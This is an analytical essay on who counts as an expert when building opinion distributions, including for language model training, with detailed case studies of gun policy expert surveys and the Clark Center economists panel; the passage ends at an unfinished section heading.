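# Who Counts as an Expert When Building Distributions of Policy Opinion

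## Expert panels, opinion distributions and the tests of expertise

An expert panel is a group of people whose answers to a question are treated as expert opinion. Governments, newspapers and researchers use such panels for questions on which most people cannot judge the evidence themselves, such as whether a tariff raises consumer prices or whether longer prison sentences deter burglary. A panel yields an opinion distribution, the share of respondents who choose each possible answer. For example, 55 percent of the economists on a panel might answer yes, 30 percent no and 15 percent uncertain. The shares depend on the sampling frame, the list or rule that determines who can be invited. The same tariff question may produce different distributions among university economists and trade ministry officials.

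Such panels have a newer use in training language models, the systems behind chatbots. A developer may want a model to report how experts divide on a policy question instead of giving one verdict, and the share of a panel holding each view is the obvious training data. The model tends to reproduce those shares, so whoever chooses the respondents also indirectly chooses what users will read about expert opinion.

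### Questions without an answer key

Most contested policy questions lack answers that someone can check, unlike spelling tests or chess puzzles. The effect of a law is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe the second. Researchers estimate the difference by comparing places and periods, and they dispute one another's comparisons. Whether the law is a good idea also depends on values, and more data will not settle disagreements about those.

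Timing is also a problem. The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) point out in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* that governments work to a political timetable and make decisions faster than scientists reach consensus. Hindsight might eventually show who was right, and so who the real experts were, but ministers, like anyone assembling training data for a model, have to decide whom to listen to before then.

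One response is to let the majority decide. In ordinary supervised learning, developers pay several people to label each example and train on the most common answer. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) object in *Jury Learning* that this settles real disagreements in favour of the largest group without anyone having chosen to do so. Majority labelling did little harm in early tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, but it does more when the task is to judge whether an online comment is toxic. Gordon and colleagues report that a toxicity classifier scoring 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, falls to 0.73 once the scoring takes proper account of people outside the majority.

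A soft label is a training target that gives every answer a share instead of marking one as correct. In *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), for example, five people judged whether each of a set of political tweets contained an enthymeme, an argument with a part left unstated. If three say yes and two say no, majority rule records only "yes", while a soft label records 0.6 for yes and 0.4 for no.

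In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise identical classifiers either on annotators' majority answers or on the full distribution of their answers. They used three datasets: logical relations between sentences, the politeness of messages, and hard-to-classify photographs. Training on full distributions raised accuracy on the sentence task from 51.75 to 55.30 percent and left it steady on the other two. Distributional alignment, meaning how closely a model's spread of answers matches that of a named group, improved on all three, as the measured gap between the model's distribution and the annotators' shrank by about 13, 16 and 32 percent. The paper's headline figure, an average reduction of 32 percent, fits only the photographs; its three results average about 20 percent. None of these tasks concerns policy, and Singh and colleagues leave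 the extension to language models for later work.

Some methods do not try to preserve disagreement. *REALM* (2026) treats each observed label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess, and gives each annotator a reliability score from 0 (pure guessing) to 1 (a perfect expert). Training estimates these scores along with the rest of the model. This approach makes sense where a right answer exists and some annotators are careless. It could be a serious mistake on a contested policy question, because the method would score a minority school of thought that answers consistently and for reasons much like a group of poor guessers.

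### Pooling several groups

Panels often combine groups: two disciplines, or academics and practitioners, the people whose knowledge comes from making, running or advocating policy. The pooled distribution is the opinion distribution that results from the combination, and the formula is a weighted average:

p(answer) = Σ_g w_g × p_g(answer)

Here p_g(answer) is the share of group g that chose the answer, and w_g is the group's weight, its share of influence on the result. The weights are zero or more and sum to 1.

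An invented example shows how much they matter. Suppose 70 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B answer yes to a question, and everyone else answers no.

| Weight of A | Weight of B | Pooled yes | Pooled no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 47.5% | 52.5% |

The majority has flipped, although no respondent has changed an answer. The flip occurs where group A's weight crosses one third. This can happen even if nobody sets weights on purpose, because a plain count weights each group by its number of responses. If 100 members of A and 300 members of B return the questionnaire, a plain count gives 190 yes answers out of 400, which is the 47.5 percent in the lower row. However, the pooled share always lies between the lowest and the highest group share, so if both groups lean yes, no choice of weights produces a no majority.

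Statisticians and philosophers call this averaging linear pooling. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* describes it as the most frequently used pooling method across many applications. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, study the case where each person supplies a probability. If three climate experts put the chance of a given warming at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the average under equal weights is 0.5. Dietrich and List call it a dictatorship when one expert has a weight of 1 and the others have 0. The share of a panel choosing an answer is a special case of linear pooling, in which each respondent in effect puts full probability on the answer he or she ticks.

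They argue that linear pooling has a good procedural defence, as a fair representation of what the individuals think, but not a good epistemic one. They say the average may not properly incorporate the information behind the individual opinions, and giving competent people more weight does not fix this. A 55 percent share for "yes" therefore describes the panel's opinions, not the probability that yes is true.

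Dietrich and List also find a problem with giving each person more weight on the matters he or she knows best, as many panel designers will want to do. If the weights vary from one event to another, the pooled probabilities may no longer add up to one. For a single survey question, the groups may therefore have unequal weights, but each group's weight has to be the same for every answer.

Weights can change results in practice as well as in invented examples. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose the "jury" whose predicted votes would decide whether a comment was toxic. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as those implicit in a large existing dataset, which changed 14 percent of the classifications. This was possible only because the system modelled each annotator separately. A model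 trained just on the share of annotators who chose each label could not have been reweighted afterwards, because it would not have learned who disagreed.

### What a policy would do and whether to adopt it

Panels ask two kinds of question that look alike on a questionnaire. Some ask for an effect estimate, which is a respondent's judgement of what a policy would cause, such as whether a higher minimum wage would reduce teenage employment. Others ask for a policy preference, which is a judgement of whether a policy should be adopted, such as whether the government should raise the minimum wage. Two economists can agree that the increase would eliminate one in a hundred teenage jobs and still disagree about whether to adopt it, because one of them cares more about the pay of the teenagers who keep their jobs.

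Collins and Evans make much the same distinction using a case from the north of England. Fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the Cumbrian fells, and government scientists had to advise on the sheep that grazed there. The farmers had two claims to a hearing, because they knew a good deal about how the sheep behaved and where the rainwater went, and they also owned the animals. To separate these claims, Collins and Evans imagine that London financiers had bought the farms just before the explosion and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have acquired the owner's say in what happened to the sheep without learning anything about sheep, and the farmers would have kept their knowledge.

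Expertise is directly relevant to effect estimates, since training, data and experience can make someone better at judging what causes what. It is only partly relevant to policy preferences. A preference depends on beliefs about effects, which an expert may well have better grounds for, and on how someone weighs gains and losses among different people, where a doctorate gives no special standing. *Expert Disagreement* (2017), a column on risk communication, says that technical experts deserve no special credibility on values and policy questions. That seems too strong when a preference depends almost entirely on a disputed effect, but it is a good reason not to treat "most experts favour the law" as a finding.

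In practice, the line between questions about effects and questions about values blurs. Nobody can answer "Do the benefits exceed the costs?", which sounds like a question about effects, without deciding how much each benefit is worth. Collins and Evans concede that they face a severe borderline problem with cars, because drivers know things about cars as users and also want things from them as citizens.

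They also suggest that a survey or a vote can represent what stakeholders want, but that experts have to take part in person because their technical contributions must respond to developments that nobody anticipated. If that is right, a questionnaire captures preferences better than it captures expertise, and a panel's effect estimates are judgements that the same people might revise after discussion.

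### Five tests of expertise

Someone still has to decide whom to invite to a panel. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered how a novice can judge between two specialists who contradict each other when he has no opinion of his own to check them against. Goldman defines an objective expert as someone who holds a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject, well beyond what most people hold, and has the skill to reach true answers to new questions in it. A reputational expert is someone whom people widely believe to be an expert, rightly or not. Goldman admits that the threshold for expertise is vague. *What Do Experts Know* points out that a student who has taken one chemistry course knows more chemistry than most people but is not an expert.

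The novice cannot directly check how many true beliefs someone has, so he needs outward signs. Goldman considers the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), evidence of interest or bias, and past track records. Even a listener who cannot follow the details of the arguments may notice that one side answers every objection and the other never does, which is some indication of who knows more. A survey that collects only ticked boxes loses this evidence. In practice, the panel builder is left with some mixture of five tests.

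**Credentials.** A degree or licence means that established members of a field judged the holder competent. Goldman observes that certifiers look for mastery of the methods they consider fundamental and belief in what they take to be the basic facts, so a credential partly records agreement with the people who issued it. Collins and Evans think credentials are a poor guide to specialist knowledge, because the handful of scientists working on a disputed question usually have the same certificates as thousands of colleagues who have never worked on it. They would count scientists as ordinary citizens outside their specialism. An economist who has spent twenty years on auction design would still qualify by credentials to answer a question about asylum policy. The AIDS treatment activists of San Francisco would not have qualified as experts on clinical trials, because they had no formal qualifications,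 even though they learned the language of the science and won a place in the expert discussion.

Selecting people by their publications on the question comes closer to what Collins and Evans call the core-set, the scientists whose experiments or theories bear directly on a controversy, perhaps a dozen people in an esoteric field. They also report that core scientists keep hearing their rivals' objections and are slow to become certain, while colleagues one step removed read simplified accounts and become certain sooner. A panel of published researchers may therefore show more doubt than a panel of the whole profession. But the publication test does not screen out researchers whose sponsors have a stake in the results. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent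 of those with drug-company sponsors. The test also excludes people who know the research but have not published any, such as a civil servant who has read every study.

Peer nomination, in which specialists name other specialists, draws on knowledge that outsiders lack. But people judge colleagues partly by their own opinions on the subject, so members of a school of thought can nominate one another. The test admits a loyal follower of a leading figure but excludes a capable critic from a neighbouring discipline whom nobody in the network knows.

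Followers matter because an opinion distribution is a head count, and Goldman shows when an extra head adds nothing. Let H be some claim and let expert X believe it. The weight of X's opinion as evidence is the ratio

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

If X accepts true claims of this kind 80 percent of the time and false ones 40 percent of the time (invented figures), the ratio is 2. When a second expert Y agrees, the novice multiplies this by a second ratio, which is how likely Y is to agree with X when H is true divided by how likely Y is to agree with X when H is false. If Y is as reliable as X and reached the view independently, the second ratio is also 2, and the total is 4. If Y copies X, Y is just as likely to agree when X is wrong, so the second ratio is 1 and the total stays at 2, however many others also copy X. Goldman concludes that a smaller group whose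 members are more reliable and more independent can outweigh a larger one. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but denies that the principle behind Goldman's argument holds in general and argues that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Even on Goldman's account, an extra opinion counts for something if it is partly independent, but surveys rarely record how respondents formed their views.

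**Experience on the job.** Collins and Evans call people like the Cumbrian farmers experience-based experts, and they reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction. These experts are small groups of specialists who have no certificates but know things the rest of the public does not. The farmers had contributory expertise, which means they knew enough to add to the science itself. They lacked interactional expertise, which is enough command of the scientists' language to make themselves heard, and the scientists were reluctant to listen. Practitioners such as border officials and prison governors pass this test, but a scholar who knows the prison system only from its statistics does not.

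Long experience is not enough to make someone an expert, and it can be one-sided. Collins and Evans note that in planning disputes, local people know precisely how a quarry will harm the area but may know little about how it would benefit the wider region, so what they know inclines them to oppose it, even apart from their interests. Watching an event does not count as experience either. In 1984 the British electricity board crashed a train into a nuclear fuel flask before an invited public and television cameras, and the flask survived. Other experts objected that the organisers had removed the wagon's wheels and the track beyond the point of impact. Few viewers could have known that leaving either in place might have made the crash worse.

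*Constructing Expertise* (Rip 2003) criticised Collins and Evans's choice of core-sets as the starting point for their theory. Collins and Evans have since described the theory as a case against both excessive reliance on science and unrestrained suspicion of experts.

Goldman thinks a record of accurate prediction may be the novice's best evidence of expertise. A novice cannot say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such questions right in advance must know something, and the novice can establish this without becoming an astronomer. By this test, a forecaster with no degree but a long run of correct predictions counts as an expert, while a young researcher with no record yet and a specialist whose questions are never settled do not.

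Track records cannot cover estimates of what would have happened under a different policy, which make up a large part of policy opinion. A forecast of next year's unemployment rate can be checked, but nobody can observe what unemployment would have been under another law. Goldman grants that a novice will only occasionally know the track records of the experts in dispute. He suggests, however, that a few verified records can justify trust in a wider group, since people with proven expertise train others and can vouch for them. This would give credentials and nominations a firmer basis than reputation. The argument is plausible for medicine or engineering, where people can see whether treatments and repairs work. It is weaker in fields with few settled predictions, where there are fewer verified records to start from. The same shortage limits attempts by some panels to weight respondents by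 their past accuracy.

Selecting experts by credentials, publications or nominations also presupposes that someone has already picked the field. Collins and Evans separate deciding which kinds of knowledge are relevant from the later judgement of who is good at them. They say they have almost nothing to offer on the first decision, beyond appeals to the habits of Western science that rule out astrology. Those habits can't settle whether a question about crime belongs to criminologists, economists or doctors.

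## Gun laws as judged by public health researchers, criminologists and economists

Researchers in several academic fields study American gun policy. Public health researchers study shootings as a cause of injury and death, much as they study car crashes. Criminologists study offending and policing, and economists study how a law changes the costs and risks that offenders and gun owners face. Since 2014, four teams have surveyed people they describe as experts on guns. The surveys' results and sampling frames differ a good deal.

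### Whom the four surveys asked

In 2017, the New York Times ran the smallest of the four surveys. It picked 32 academics, whom it described as having published extensively in peer-reviewed journals, and asked them to score 29 policies by how well each would prevent gun homicides and mass shootings. *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts* (Smart, Morral and Schell, 2021) reports that supporters of gun control on this panel outnumbered opponents 27 to five. The five opponents scored the policies in a markedly different pattern, but the newspaper averaged everyone's scores together.

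The Harvard Injury Control Research Center's *Firearm Researcher Surveys* use a more formal sampling frame. Researchers qualified if they had been first author of at least one peer-reviewed article on firearms since 2011. The centre left out co-authors because public health papers tend to have more of them, which would have given that field too much weight. In March 2014 its staff reviewed 1,180 citations from keyword searches of academic databases. They discarded book reviews, law journals and papers on such subjects as military history and nail guns, which left 468 citations with 358 distinct first authors, 287 of whom had working email addresses. Hemenway and Nolan's *The scientific agreement on firearm issues* describes the first 15 of these short monthly surveys. On average, 322 researchers received each survey and 109 (34 percent) replied. About 46 percent of respondents worked in public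 health and 32 percent in sociology or criminology. The centre looked for people publishing in public health, public policy, sociology and criminology, but not economics, so an economist probably had to publish outside economics journals to be sure of an invitation.

In *Expert Views on Gun Laws*, Berg, Lott and Mauser (2019) set out to check whether the Times panel was representative. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published the article in its magazine. To be included, public health researchers needed to have published at least one empirical study of firearms in a peer-reviewed journal between 2000 and 2018. The criminologists and economists came from lists that Lott and Mauser compiled for an earlier survey, which stopped in 2014. Cato also published that survey. Lott and Mauser found its economists by searching the economics journals in the JSTOR archive for the phrase "gun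 control". The search returned 234 hits, and they listed 53 researchers after reading the articles.

The three fields replied to the 2019 survey at very different rates:

| Field | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Share of invitations | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 167 | 50 | 30% | 62% | 42% |
| Criminology | 60 | 38 | 63% | 22% | 32% |
| Economics | 43 | 32 | 74% | 16% | 27% |

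(The article puts the number of invitations at 277, but its three groups add up to 270.)

Smart and her co-authors work at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation. Theirs is the only one of the four surveys that sought practitioners as well as academics. They invited 149 academics, each of whom had either five publications on gun policy or a first-authored paper with at least 30 citations. They also asked organisations ranging from the National Rifle Association to the Brady Campaign to Prevent Gun Violence to nominate experts, which added 136 names. The list also included 20 writers of think-tank commentaries and 20 congressional staff. Across two rounds, in 2016 and 2020, 173 people gave usable answers. In the second round, 136 of the 299 people the researchers reached replied, or 45 percent.

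### Scores by discipline

Berg and colleagues asked for effect estimates on a scale from 1 (not effective at all) to 10 (extremely effective). Respondents scored 33 policies, once for their effect on murder and once for mass public shootings. Twenty of the policies came from the Times survey, and all of those restrict guns. Berg and colleagues added five more restrictions and eight policies that would loosen the law, such as eliminating gun-free zones, the public places where even people with a permit may not carry a gun. These are the average scores for murder on four of the policies:

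| Policy | Times panel | Public health | Criminology | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks on private gun sales | 7.30 | 5.63 | 3.03 | 2.03 |
| No sales to people convicted of violent misdemeanours | 7.10 | 7.15 | 4.34 | 2.75 |
| Assault weapons ban | 5.00 | 3.88 | 1.71 | 2.25 |
| Eliminating gun-free zones | not asked | 2.74 | 4.94 | 6.93 |

The Times columns are not strictly comparable with the rest, because the newspaper asked about gun homicides while Berg and colleagues asked about murder by any means. They made the change because murderers who cannot get a gun might use something else.

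The same pattern holds across the whole list. Among the American respondents, public health researchers gave the 25 restrictions an average rating of 5.05 for reducing murder, while criminologists gave them 2.67 and economists 1.70. The order reverses for the eight policies that loosen gun laws, which averaged 2.76, 4.53 and 6.61 respectively.

It would be easy to conclude from this that economists and public health researchers rank gun policies in nearly opposite orders. The figures do not support that. Berg and colleagues compare the rankings with Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 when two groups put the policies in the same order, −1 when the orders are exactly opposite and 0 when they are unrelated. Between economists and public health researchers it is −0.15 for mass shootings and −0.38 for murder. The first is close to no relationship at all, and the second is a modest negative one.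 (The article gives its significance level as 0.03 percent, but with 33 policies a coefficient of that size is significant at about 3 percent, so the authors seem to have misplaced the decimal point. Several other correlations in the article look misprinted too.)

Even this mild opposition depends on the eight loosening policies. Economists scored all eight above every restriction, while public health researchers put them near the bottom. Among the 20 restrictions from the Times list, the correlation between the two fields' scores for mass shootings is +0.71. Economists thought hardly any of these laws would do much, but they ranked them in roughly the same order as public health researchers did. For murder the correlation is 0.08, or practically no relationship. The apparent disagreement between the fields therefore depends on which policies the survey includes as well as on who answers.

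The scale may also hide some disagreement, because a respondent who thinks arming teachers would do nothing has to tick 1, and so does one who thinks it would get children killed. Smart and colleagues make this criticism of the Times survey, and it applies equally to Berg and colleagues. In groups this small, a few people can also move an average a long way. The 32 economists included four from outside the United States. Without them, the economists' score for background checks falls from 2.03 to 1.37, which implies that the four gave it between 6 and 7 on average.

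Berg and colleagues also infer that the Times panel consisted mostly of public health researchers, because its scores resemble those of their own public health group. Only about three of the 32 panelists had doctorates in economics, which gives the inference some support. But similar answers are weak evidence of a shared discipline. Since 27 of the 32 supported gun control, the panel could have included many criminologists who supported it and still produced the same averages.

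Smart and colleagues doubt that discipline explains much. They cite one of the Harvard surveys, with 140 respondents, in which 66 percent of researchers in public health or medicine and 58 percent of those in other fields disagreed that looser state laws on carrying concealed guns had reduced crime. They think the contrast with Berg and colleagues most likely arose because the two samples contained different proportions of people who favour gun control. That may well be right for criminologists, but it is much less persuasive for economists. In the Harvard survey, 59 percent of the "other fields" group worked in criminology or sociology and 15 percent in public policy, so few can have been economists, and the comparison hardly tests the widest gap that Berg and colleagues found.

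Hemenway and Nolan also found more agreement within public health and medicine than in the other disciplines, though they found consensus overall. For example, 84 percent of respondents agreed that a gun in the home increases the risk of suicide, and 8 percent disagreed. Respondents also agreed that the costs of gun availability are typically greater than the benefits, which is partly a value judgement. The centre also asked people to rate the quality of the evidence for each statement, and most rated it strong or very strong for only three statements. A model trained only on the shares of agreement would lack these ratings and might present a widely held opinion as a well-established finding.

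### Changing the mix

The weighted average that pools shares of answers works for average scores as well. For background checks and murder, the mix of people who replied to Berg and colleagues gives

(50 × 5.63 + 38 × 3.03 + 32 × 2.03) / 120 = 3.85,

which is the total that their article reports. Now suppose that a panel is 80 percent public health researchers, 10 percent criminologists and 10 percent economists, and that each field's average stays the same. The pooled score rises to 5.01, a difference of 1.16 points.

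The next table adds two other mixes and does the same for eliminating gun-free zones.

| Mix of public health, criminology and economics | Background checks | Eliminating gun-free zones |
|---|---|---|
| People who replied (50, 38, 32) | 3.85 | 4.55 |
| People invited (167, 60, 43) | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| One third each | 3.56 | 4.87 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 5.01 | 3.38 |

The pooled panel rates eliminating gun-free zones as more effective at reducing murder than background checks when the fields are weighted by how many researchers replied, but the order reverses when they are weighted by how many Berg and colleagues invited. The order changes once public health researchers make up about 53 percent of the panel, if the ratio of criminologists to economists stays the same. Public health researchers made up only 42 percent of respondents because they replied less often than the others.

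The mix of fields among the people invited has no special authority either. It depends on how many people publish in each field, how many names appear on a typical paper and how broad the search was. The Harvard rule of counting only first authors would presumably have reduced the public health share. A seemingly minor procedural choice can therefore determine which of two opposed policies "the experts" prefer.

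### RAND's two camps

Smart and colleagues refuse to calculate an average for gun experts. They argue that nobody has the information to draw a representative sample of them, so an average would mostly reflect how many people from each side happened to be in the survey. They compare such an average to saying that the typical resident of America's two coasts lives in the middle of the country. They aimed to recruit people with opposing views and describe each side separately.

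The survey covered 19 policies and ten outcomes. Eight of the outcomes could in principle be counted: gun suicides, gun homicides, accidental gun deaths, mass shootings, property crime, participation in hunting and sport shooting, defensive gun use and gun sales. For these, respondents gave the level they would expect with the law as a percentage of the level without it, so 93 meant a fall of 7 percent. They rated the effect on the other two, privacy and the right to bear arms, on a seven-point scale from "major threat" to "major protection". All respondents were instructed to imagine a typical state whose gun laws went no further than federal law, to allow for how well the state would enforce the new policy, and to give the effect after enough time had passed, such as five years. They also gave their policy preferences by rating each policy overall from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

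The researchers then grouped respondents by these overall opinions using latent class analysis, a statistical method that finds clusters of people with similar answers. Almost everyone fell clearly into one of two clusters. The 26 members of the "permissive" camp favour looser laws and mostly feel close to the National Rifle Association. The 147 members of the "restrictive" camp favour tighter laws and feel close to gun control groups such as Everytown for Gun Safety. About a third of each camp described themselves as policy advocates.

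The median member of each camp expected the following:

| Policy and outcome | Permissive camp | Restrictive camp |
|---|---|---|
| Universal background checks: gun homicides | no change | 10% fall |
| Ban on assault weapons and large magazines: mass shootings | no change | 15% fall |
| Carrying a concealed gun without a permit: gun homicides | 2.5% fall | 7% rise |
| Eliminating gun-free zones: mass shootings | 10% fall | 3% rise |

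The two camps disagreed about the direction of an effect, as in the last two rows, in only six of the 190 combinations of policy and outcome. In another 96, one camp expected some effect and the other expected none.

On the few policies where the two camps expect opposite effects, a pooled estimate depends heavily on how the camps are weighted. For eliminating gun-free zones, the permissive camp's mean estimate is a 7.4 percent fall in gun homicides and the restrictive camp's is a 4.5 percent rise. Counting each respondent equally gives the restrictive camp 85 percent of the weight and produces a rise of 2.7 percent, while counting each camp equally produces a fall of 1.4 percent. Smart and colleagues say that the sizes of their camps don't show how many experts hold each view, because they did not draw a representative sample. If so, neither pooled figure should be called the expert estimate.

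### Facts or values

Smart and colleagues tested whether the permissive and restrictive camps in the gun debate have different priorities, as each side tends to suspect. The permissive camp might, for example, care more about constitutional rights and the restrictive camp more about deaths. The researchers tried to predict respondents' overall opinions of policies from the respondents' estimates of the policies' effects on ten outcomes. A formula that weights the outcomes separately for each camp should predict opinions much better than a single formula if the camps have different priorities, but not if they care about the same outcomes and differ only in what they expect laws to do.

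The formula with separate weights predicted opinions only slightly better than the single formula, explaining 77 percent of the variation in overall opinions rather than 76 percent. It came within one point of the actual opinion, on the five-point scale, in 93 percent of cases, compared with 92 percent for the single formula. Expected gun homicides had by far the strongest association with opinion. If a respondent thought a policy would raise them by an extra 3.3 percentage points, the odds of a more favourable rating fell by about three quarters. Gun suicides had the next strongest association, followed by privacy. Smart and colleagues conclude that the disagreement between the camps is almost entirely about the effects of gun laws rather than their aims.

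The first half of that conclusion seems solid to the extent that respondents meant what they wrote. But a person who already likes a law may talk up its benefits, and the researchers accept that their data fit this explanation equally well. They reply that better evidence would still be useful, since both camps at least argue in terms of lives saved.

The second half is weaker, partly because of what the model treats as an effect. The median member of the restrictive camp thought that none of the 19 policies affected the right to bear arms, while the median member of the permissive camp thought that all but one did. Nobody can count threats to a right the way they count homicides. Someone who reads the right narrowly will say that a licensing rule doesn't affect it. That is at least partly a legal and moral judgement, but the model treats it as a different expectation about the law's consequences.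 For example, both camps expected special taxes on guns and ammunition to have little or no effect on deaths, but they differed sharply over whether the taxes threatened rights and privacy, and the median overall opinion was 1 in the permissive camp and 4 in the restrictive camp.

Another problem is that the researchers had to fill in about half of the numerical estimates their model needed statistically, because they kept the questionnaire short by giving each person only a random part of it. Respondents supplied the other 9,125. The researchers based the missing estimates partly on each person's overall opinion of the policy, apparently assuming that opinions and estimates are related in the same way in both camps. That would tend to hide a real difference in priorities. The analysis still found that the right to bear arms and gun suicides counted for more in the permissive camp, and gun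 homicides for more in the restrictive camp. With only 26 permissive respondents, it's hard to say how large these differences are.

If the dispute is largely factual, research should eventually show who is closer to the truth, but there is not much research yet. A 2020 RAND review examined 144 combinations of policy and outcome and found that more than half had no rigorous studies. One of the few well-studied policies is "stand your ground" laws, which let people use deadly force in public without first trying to retreat. All six studies in the review linked these laws to more gun homicides, with a median increase of 7 percent. The restrictive camp's median estimate was a 5 percent increase, and the permissive camp's was a 5 percent decrease. Another well-studied policy is laws that punish owners when a child gets hold of a gun. Studies of young people suggest that these laws reduce accidental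 gun injuries and deaths by about 9 percent. For accidental gun deaths at all ages, the restrictive camp estimated a 10 percent decrease and the permissive camp a 3.5 percent decrease. Smart and colleagues regard both estimates as broadly consistent with the research. These comparisons are about the closest gun policy comes to the track records that Goldman recommends, but two policies are too few to settle which camp deserves more trust.

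### Objections to the surveys

Critics can fairly say that some of the people running these surveys are parties to the debate. Lott wrote *More Guns, Less Crime* and heads the Crime Prevention Research Center. Mauser handled the survey of criminologists and economists himself, and in the earlier survey he telephoned economists who had not replied. Lott, Mauser and Berg end their article by questioning whether public health research on guns should receive so much money. On the other side, Hemenway co-wrote a published defence of the public health approach to gun violence. RAND included Lott, Mauser and Hemenway on the list of researchers it invited to give their opinions.

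The arithmetic can be right whatever an author's commitments, and readers can recalculate the pooled scores of Berg and colleagues from the paper's table. Those commitments are a greater danger in earlier choices that are harder to check, such as whom to survey and which policies to ask about. RAND handled this better than the others. It registered its study plan in advance, released its data and code, and had both Everytown and the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association, review the questions.

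Low response is a serious problem for the pooled figures, as the two mixes above show, but less of a problem for the finding that the disciplines differ. Eleven of the 43 economists whom Berg and colleagues invited did not reply. If all eleven had given background checks the maximum score of 10, the economists' average would still have been only 4.07, against 5.63 for the public health researchers who replied. The public health average is less certain, because 117 researchers did not answer. But those 117 would have had to average about 1.9 to bring their field down to the criminologists' 3.03. That seems unlikely unless people with a low opinion of gun laws were especially reluctant to answer, which is possible. Berg and colleagues also asked people who did not consider themselves experts not to take part, which may explain some of the missing replies.

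Keyword searches can be repeated by other people and do not rely on the organiser's acquaintances, but they are crude. Both the Harvard centre and Berg and colleagues accept a single qualifying paper, so a doctor who once wrote about gun injuries counts as much as someone who has spent a career evaluating gun laws. RAND used a stricter test based on citations and excluded researchers whose work was purely descriptive, but citation tests favour older researchers and fields where people cite one another a lot. The lists of Berg and colleagues also have different end dates, so a public health researcher who first published on guns in 2017 could take part but an economist who did so could not.

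Another objection is that public health is a field with a mission. The Harvard Injury Control Research Center states that its mission is to reduce the burden of injury and violence on society. Someone who joins such a field may well be more inclined to believe that a restriction works. But a researcher who badly wants fewer deaths still has to work out which laws prevent them, and has good reason to get the answer right. In RAND's survey, both camps' opinions of policies depended most on how they expected the policies to affect gun deaths, so the goal of reducing deaths does not set public health apart.

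According to the Cato Institute article on the earlier survey, economists are generally more sceptical of regulation and pay more attention to its unintended effects. The article cites this, and the less lopsided ratio of Democrats to Republicans in economics than in sociology, as reasons to expect economists and criminologists to answer differently. Scepticism of regulation could lower economists' estimates of what gun laws achieve, just as a mission to prevent injuries could raise those of public health researchers. It would therefore be inconsistent to discount only one field's estimates because of its outlook.

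The fields may also differ because their members disagree about how often people would switch to other weapons. RAND asked how many additional homicides by other means would follow if a law prevented 100 gun homicides. The median permissive respondent expected 25, and the median restrictive respondent expected two. For suicides the figures were 50 and four. Economists who expect a lot of switching would give gun laws low scores for reducing murder, whatever they think of guns. Neither the Times nor Berg and colleagues asked about suicide, although it accounts for more American gun deaths than homicide does. Asking about it might have changed the scores in every field, and would have covered a subject on which public health researchers have done much of their work.

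## The Clark Center panel of economists from elite universities

A standing panel at the University of Chicago asks the same economists to respond to new statements every few weeks, on subjects from bank bailouts to ticket resale, whereas the gun surveys each dealt with a single subject. News reports often use the panel's results to sum up what economists think. Chicago Booth, the university's business school, created it in 2011 as the IGM Economic Experts Panel, named after the school's Initiative on Global Markets. The school's Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets now runs it, along with a European panel and a finance panel. Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels* describes the members of all three as senior faculty at the most elite research universities in the United States and Europe.

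### Who sits on the panel

The organisers picked the members themselves. They said they wanted distinguished economists with a keen interest in public policy, from the major areas of economics and different parts of the country, including older and younger scholars as well as Democrats, Republicans and independents (statement of aims reproduced in The Dangerous Economist, 2011). In practice, the sampling frame for the American panel is the senior faculty of seven departments: Berkeley, Chicago, Harvard, MIT, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, say that the design gives the seven equal representation. Economists at other universities cannot be members, even if they have spent their careers studying a policy such as the minimum wage.

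In their statement, the organisers also claim that about 40 opinions are enough to reflect a broader population if the sample is representative. Nobody can check whether their sample is, because they did not draw it from a list of economists. Even a random sample of 40 economists would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way around a share of 50 percent.

The American panel began with 41 members. After about two years the Clark Center added ten more, including Abhijit Banerjee of MIT and Hilary Hoynes of Berkeley, all from the same seven universities. The new members responded to 16 old statements to give readers a sense of their views, and the original members could say where they would now vote differently. Neither set of answers changed the published charts, which still show the original members' views at the time. Anyone who trains a model on the charts will therefore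 use some opinions that panelists have since publicly revised.

Chicago Booth launched the European panel after Britain voted in 2016 to leave the European Union. The panel had 50 economists from 27 universities and business schools, a much wider spread of institutions, although four of the 50 worked at Chicago Booth.

Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, collected the three panels' answers up to January 2026 to test language models against them. Their dataset covers 179 economists, 44 percent of whom come from seven American universities: 20 from the University of Chicago (including its business school), 15 from Harvard, ten each from Stanford and Yale, nine from MIT, eight from Berkeley and seven from Princeton. The London School of Economics and London Business School follow with five each.

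The American panel contributes 759 questions, the European panel 98, and the finance panel 29. The European figure looks too low, because Gürdal and Torul count only one question as common to the American and European panels, while the Clark Center's library of past polls lists many, including statements about Google's dominance and auctions of the radio spectrum. Still, a model trained on this dataset would mostly learn what professors at seven American universities think.

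Members answer on their own. On the European panel, for example, they each receive the questions by email and may consult whatever they like before replying. Gordon and Dahl report that members and the public can suggest topics, and that the organisers usually send members a draft so they can point out unclear wording.

### Members who give no opinion

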